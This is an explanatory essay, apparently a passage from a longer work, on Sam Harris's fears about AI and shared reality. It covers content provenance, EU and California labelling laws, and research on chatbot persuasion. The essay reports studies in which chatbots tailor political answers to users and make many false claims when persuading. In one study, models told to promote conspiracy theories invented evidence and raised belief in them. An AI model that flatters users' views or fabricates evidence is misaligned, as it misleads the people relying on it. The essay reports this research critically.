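That answers part of the objection. Getty would have no monopoly on signing, and a freelancer with the right phone could produce a file with credentials as good as an agency's. But somebody still has to decide which certificates the checking software accepts, and openness doesn't help a witness whose phone can't sign at all. The most important videos often come from bystanders with old phones, while the first people to benefit from signing had new or expensive equipment. Leica released the first camera with built-in Content Credentials in 2023, and Google added them to its Pixel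 10 phone cameras in 2025.

How much this matters depends on how people treat unsigned recordings. If editors count a signature as one more piece of evidence, the bystander is no worse off than before. But if the public comes to assume that unsigned recordings are fake, Harris is right, and anyone caught on a bystander's video can use the missing signature to dismiss it.

### Labelling laws

Governments have begun to require what companies had promised to do voluntarily. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required clear labels on deepfakes and on AI-generated text published on matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) introduces voluntary guidance on these duties. Companies that provide generators must also mark the output in a machine-readable form. Lewis Silkin's *The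 Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that this requirement applied from 2 August to new systems and from 2 December to those already on the market.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect in the same week of August. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), it required providers with more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in AI-made images, video and audio, offer a visible label, and give the public a free detection tool. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that SB 1000, a law of 30 September, dropped the one-million threshold with immediate effect and rewrote the providers' duties.

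The rules for platforms may matter more, given the result of The Washington Post's test. From January 2027, large platforms in California must detect standard provenance data, tell users about it and let them inspect it, according to the California Legislature's analysis of SB 1000. A platform that strips the credentials from every upload will struggle to comply. According to BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853*, makers of cameras and other recording devices must also offer users the option of a hidden mark on models first produced for sale in the state from 2028. This should gradually weaken the gatekeeper objection.

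None of this stops a forger from running a free model and leaving out the marks. Shykula and colleagues made 1,626 of their clips with such models, and the fastest took about three minutes per clip on a single data-centre chip. The office of Senator Josh Becker, who authored SB 1000, concedes in *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) that transparency alone cannot prevent election misinformation. The laws should make honest AI content easier to recognise, but whether they do the same for dishonest content depends on how many forgers use mainstream products and don't remove the marks.

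### How much of the internet is AI-made

Harris said in 2023 that most of the internet could be fake in perhaps two years, and Schick forecast that 90% of online content would be AI-generated by 2025. Nobody has measured the whole internet, but two companies have published estimates for new writing on the web. The marketing firm Graphite sampled 65,000 English-language articles and classified about half of those published in late 2024 as mainly AI-written, with little growth in the following months. Ahrefs, which sells search-engine data, examined 900,000 new web pages from April 2025. It found some AI-generated text on 74% of them, but only 2.5% were entirely AI-written.

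Schick's forecast was therefore much too high for pages that AI wrote alone, but closer for pages with any AI text. The large share of mixed pages also fits her prediction that nearly all content would become partly AI-made. Both companies based their figures on detection software, so her objections to detectors apply to them too. The estimates also leave out video, social media posts and everything that was already online.

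Harris's remark is harder to judge because "fake" can mean AI-made or false. If it means AI-made, he was roughly right about new articles and probably wrong about the internet as a whole. If it means false, these figures don't help, because text can be accurate or false whether AI or a person wrote it.

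## Personalised information, amplification and free speech

People could lose their shared reality even without deepfakes. In episode 326, Harris described a future in which each person consults an AI that tailors its answers to them, until people can no longer understand one another. Such hyper-personalisation gives each person information that nobody else sees in the same form.

Harris credited one illustration to Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and critic of social media. Wikipedia shows everyone the same article, so people who disagree about a subject can at least argue over the same sentences. Lanier imagined a Wikipedia with a different article for each reader. He had used the idea in the 2020 documentary *The Social Dilemma* to describe how social media feeds already chose different posts for different people. Generative AI could also write the posts.

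Harris also mentioned acquaintances who seemed, from their behaviour on Twitter, to have gone mad. If he couldn't see what they had been reading, even a reasonable response to it might have looked insane to him. But a feed that favours angry posts could also make fairly ordinary people look mad, so the example doesn't show that his acquaintances lived in a different reality.

The argument holds only if AI tailors the facts it gives people, not just its tone or opinions, and people rely on those answers without comparing them with anyone else's. Partisan newspapers tailor facts too, but a left-wing reader can buy a right-wing paper and see what its readers believe. People can't look up a stranger's conversation with a chatbot, so the hostile critics on whom Rauch's system of shared knowledge relies may never see an error in it.

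### A documentary on request

Harris's most extreme case was a prompt asking for a 45-minute documentary that denies the Holocaust. The AI clips in the detection experiments lasted only seconds, but anyone can join clips into a film. A 45-minute film would need 540 five-second clips, which the fastest model that Shykula and colleagues used would generate in 27 hours on one data-centre chip, or in under three hours on ten.

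A language model could write the script and a cloned voice could read it. Keeping people and places consistent across hundreds of clips is harder, but that matters less in a documentary, which can cut between narration, still pictures and archive footage. So one person could probably make a crude version within a few days using existing tools. Making a convincing one from a single prompt is harder, and mainstream services would probably refuse the request.

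Holocaust deniers made films long before generative AI, so the new element is a film that answers one viewer's doubts. Research on chatbots gives some idea of how much that tailoring would help to persuade people.

### Do chatbots adapt to the user?

Chatbots adjust their political answers to the person asking. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models invented news items based on 450 American policy dilemmas. Each prompt included a description of the user's political group, an opinion from the user, both, or neither. A panel of three models, including two of the 13, scored each answer from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

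Stated opinions and political labels both shifted the answers, but the models that followed stated opinions most closely weren't necessarily the ones that responded most to a label. A user may not have to supply the label each time. According to *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), ChatGPT infers details about its users and carries their preferences and opinions from one conversation to the next.

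These are mostly differences of opinion, and people can hold different opinions while still sharing a reality. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) cites work by Vijjini and colleagues that comes closer to Harris's fear. They found that models' performance on general knowledge, mathematics and programming varied with the user's attributes. But making more mistakes for some users is different from giving each user a separate set of facts.

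### How much personalisation adds

The largest experiments on AI persuasion found that personalisation helped very little. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) describes experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The model argued for a position the researchers had chosen, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

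The researchers personalised the arguments in several ways. The simplest was to give the model the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it. In the most elaborate, a second model used this information, along with details such as age and political party, to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. The table compares the average gain from personalisation with the gains from other changes.

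| Change | Extra persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Personalising the argument | 0.43 |
| Using ten times the computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Using a version of GPT-4o with newer training from its developer | 3.50 |

Models persuaded people mainly by making a lot of checkable claims, and many of these were false. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, since telling one model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive.

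This is good evidence against the fear that a campaign could use personal data to find the perfect argument for each voter. It is weaker evidence against Harris's fear that millions of assistants will each confirm something different. The experiments pushed people towards positions set in advance, but an AI that agrees with its user doesn't have to persuade anyone. A direct test would follow users of more and less agreeable assistants for months, then check whether they still agreed on basic facts.

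A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with several groups of people, including elite debaters, four of them world champions. AI changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, but it had no advantage over coached debaters when it had to write at human speed and length. Five to ten months after the conversations, AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This suggests that months of use matter because the effect of a single conversation mostly wears off, while a person who consults the same assistant every day keeps renewing it.

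Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 is a perfect match).

### Chatbots for and against conspiracy theories

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that talking to GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed reduced participants' belief in it by about 20% on average. The effect was still there two months later. This was encouraging, since many people had assumed that evidence could not change believers' minds.

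The same method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue for or against it. With a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary version gave similar results.

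In the last experiment, the researchers told four newer models to promote the theory and allowed them to invent evidence.

| Model | Conversations in which it promoted the theory | Change in belief (points) | Claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

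GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, so a developer can build a capable model that resists this use. Newer models have replaced all four, and developers can loosen or tighten such safeguards.

Other results are more reassuring. When a chatbot corrected its false claims straight afterwards, belief fell below its starting level. Participants also wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. A chatbot that argued against a theory cut the share of participants who would publicly post in favour of the theory by 24 percentage points, while one that promoted it raised that share by at most about 9 points, which could have been due to chance. People may therefore be more careful about what they repeat than about what they privately believe.

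But these participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot and started out undecided. Harris said Rogan ignored a free fact-check of claims he already believed. People who choose an assistant because it agrees with them are unlikely to ask it to correct them.

### Could everyone get the same answers?

A few widely used models might instead make people's views more alike. Millions of people who ask the same chatbot whether Covid vaccines killed 17 million people will probably get much the same answer, even if its tone varies. In the 2026 conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues found no reliable link between people's politics and how much the chatbot changed their views. A truthful chatbot could therefore bring the two parties closer on well-documented questions.

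That works only if people use similar chatbots. The four models in the table behaved very differently under the same instructions, and people could divide by chatbot as they once did by newspaper. On this evidence, people will most likely agree on settled facts but differ more in their opinions and in which facts they hear about.

Agreement would also give AI companies a lot of power. In their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues warn that these companies could tilt public debates by choosing which positions their models argue for. If most people learned about an election from the same two or three models, a bias in those models could mislead all of those people in the same direction.

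### Freedom of speech and freedom of reach

Harris had already discussed with Auerbach, in episode 319, who should control public information. He described a trade-off between sanity and liberty: a society that lets everyone say anything to everyone may lose its ability to think clearly. He compared this with homelessness, where a city that never moves anyone off the street respects homeless people's liberty but may leave those with severe mental illness untreated and make public places unusable for everyone else.

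The comparison shows how a liberty can harm people who never agreed to the risk, but it is less helpful in deciding what to do. A doctor can examine one person and a judge can hear an appeal, but no comparable procedure exists for establishing that a public conversation has become insane. Anyone who made that judgement would also have a stake in the result.

Harris tried to soften the trade-off by distinguishing freedom of speech from freedom of reach. On this view, people may have a right to publish a false claim about vaccines, but they have no right to amplification, the extra spread that a platform's ranking system gives a post. A platform has to rank posts anyway, so declining to promote one is different from deleting it.

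This difference is real, but it shrinks when most people find everything through ranked feeds. A post that the ranking system shows to nobody is only technically public. Limits on reach are also harder to notice than deletions, so the author may not know there is anything to appeal.

### Auerbach's objections

Auerbach objected that platforms cannot filter misinformation precisely. A filter strict enough to catch most false posts will also catch satire, honest mistakes and unpopular claims that turn out to be true. Deepfake detection also produces false alarms, but falsehood is harder to define than AI generation.

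The conspiracy experiments support him. In one, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate information. When it promoted a conspiracy theory, the share of its claims that were false fell from 23% to 6%. It still raised belief in the theory by 4.6 points, partly by presenting true facts without the context that would have explained them. A filter that checked claims one at a time would miss much of this.

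Auerbach also objected that narratives now grow from the bottom up. Investigators could trace the Soviet story about AIDS to a letter in one newspaper, but an online conspiracy theory may have thousands of contributors who each add a screenshot or a suspicion, so removing any one of them makes little difference. Alicia Wanless is similarly sceptical in the podcast episode *Why Information Refuses to Be Controlled* (Bateman and Wanless, 2025), which discusses why attempts to control information often do more harm than good.

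Both objections are stronger against judging individual posts than against slowing everything down. In April 2020 WhatsApp limited users to passing on frequently forwarded messages to one chat at a time, regardless of content, and reported that their spread fell by 70%. A platform can apply such a rule without deciding what is true, but the rule slows accurate warnings as much as rumours and does little about beliefs that a group already shares.

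In episode 326, seven weeks after the conversation with Auerbach was released, Harris acknowledged a danger on his own side, that elites can enforce agreement prematurely. For example, in February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that Covid was man-made, then stopped in May as the US government looked into a possible laboratory leak. The company had treated an open question as settled. People who remember that have some reason to distrust the next consensus, even if it is correct.

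### Blame moves to social media and podcasts

In 2025 and 2026 Harris blamed the loss of shared reality mostly on social media and large podcasts. After the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was murdered in September 2025, he wrote that "platforms like X and TikTok are destroying our culture". He had deleted his Twitter account nearly three years earlier, but had spent time over the previous 48 hours studying reactions to the killing. He also complained that foreign adversaries were creating or amplifying some of the most divisive material, on platforms that Americans had built.

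The essay's explanation is mostly about ranking. In the extracts in Why Evolution Is True's *Sam Harris* (2025), a blog post, Harris says that platforms amplify "tribal hatreds" because this keeps people engaged. He adds that anyone who sees a stranger celebrate a murder can easily conclude that the stranger speaks for a large faction. The same caution applies to his own evidence, because he spent two days reading reactions to an assassination and probably saw many of the worst ones.

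His interviews suggest the same emphasis. According to its abstract, *The Rise of Technofascists* (Frum, 2025) includes Harris discussing the "collapse of the information commons". *The Crisis of Truth in American Politics* (The Prof G Pod, January 2026) listed conspiracy thinking and the growing difficulty of agreeing on basic facts among his topics. That August, Bharara (2026) introduced him in *Trumpism is Fracturing* as warning of a "great unraveling" in American public life. None of these descriptions mentions AI.

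Sam Harris was still interested in AI, which was the main subject of episode 469, but there too the example of minds already damaged came from social media. According to the transcript published by The Singju Post (2026), he called Elon Musk "algorithm-poisoned" and the most depressing case he knew of what social media can do to a life. Tristan Harris called social media a "baby AI" that had been powerful enough to break down shared reality. If he is right, the change of emphasis is smaller than it looks, because a ranking system is a personalised AI that chooses material instead of writing it.

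Podcasts fit this explanation less well. In episode 468, Sam Harris attacked conspiracy thinking among Rogan and others, whose shows reach millions of people in the same form. Many of those listeners subscribed, so the shows would keep a large audience even if a platform stopped promoting them. Neither hyper-personalisation nor amplification fully explains the problem here, which is a shared picture that Harris considers false.

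On Making Sense in March 2026, Harris asked Christakis about possible remedies, including lawsuits, a change in social norms and the repeal of Section 230, the US law that largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Christakis was undecided about Section 230. He favoured giving more prominence to people who post under their own names, because anonymity makes people behave worse. But he did not want to abolish anonymity, since that would help totalitarian governments.

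Christakis also said he once used Twitter to find experts, including one who explained, around the start of the war in Ukraine, how poor maintenance was ruining the tyres of military trucks. His feed no longer shows him such posts, and he has moved to Bluesky, a smaller network, where he has a tenth as many followers.

In the September essay, Harris advised people to leave social media, read good books and "real journalism", find their friends and enjoy life. Several readers of Why Evolution Is True asked where to find this journalism. One said that people have to compile their own list of reliable sources, and that recommendations on Twitter are a good way to find them. Logging off may make people calmer and better informed, but they still have to decide which sources to trust, and those who choose different ones can still disagree about the facts.
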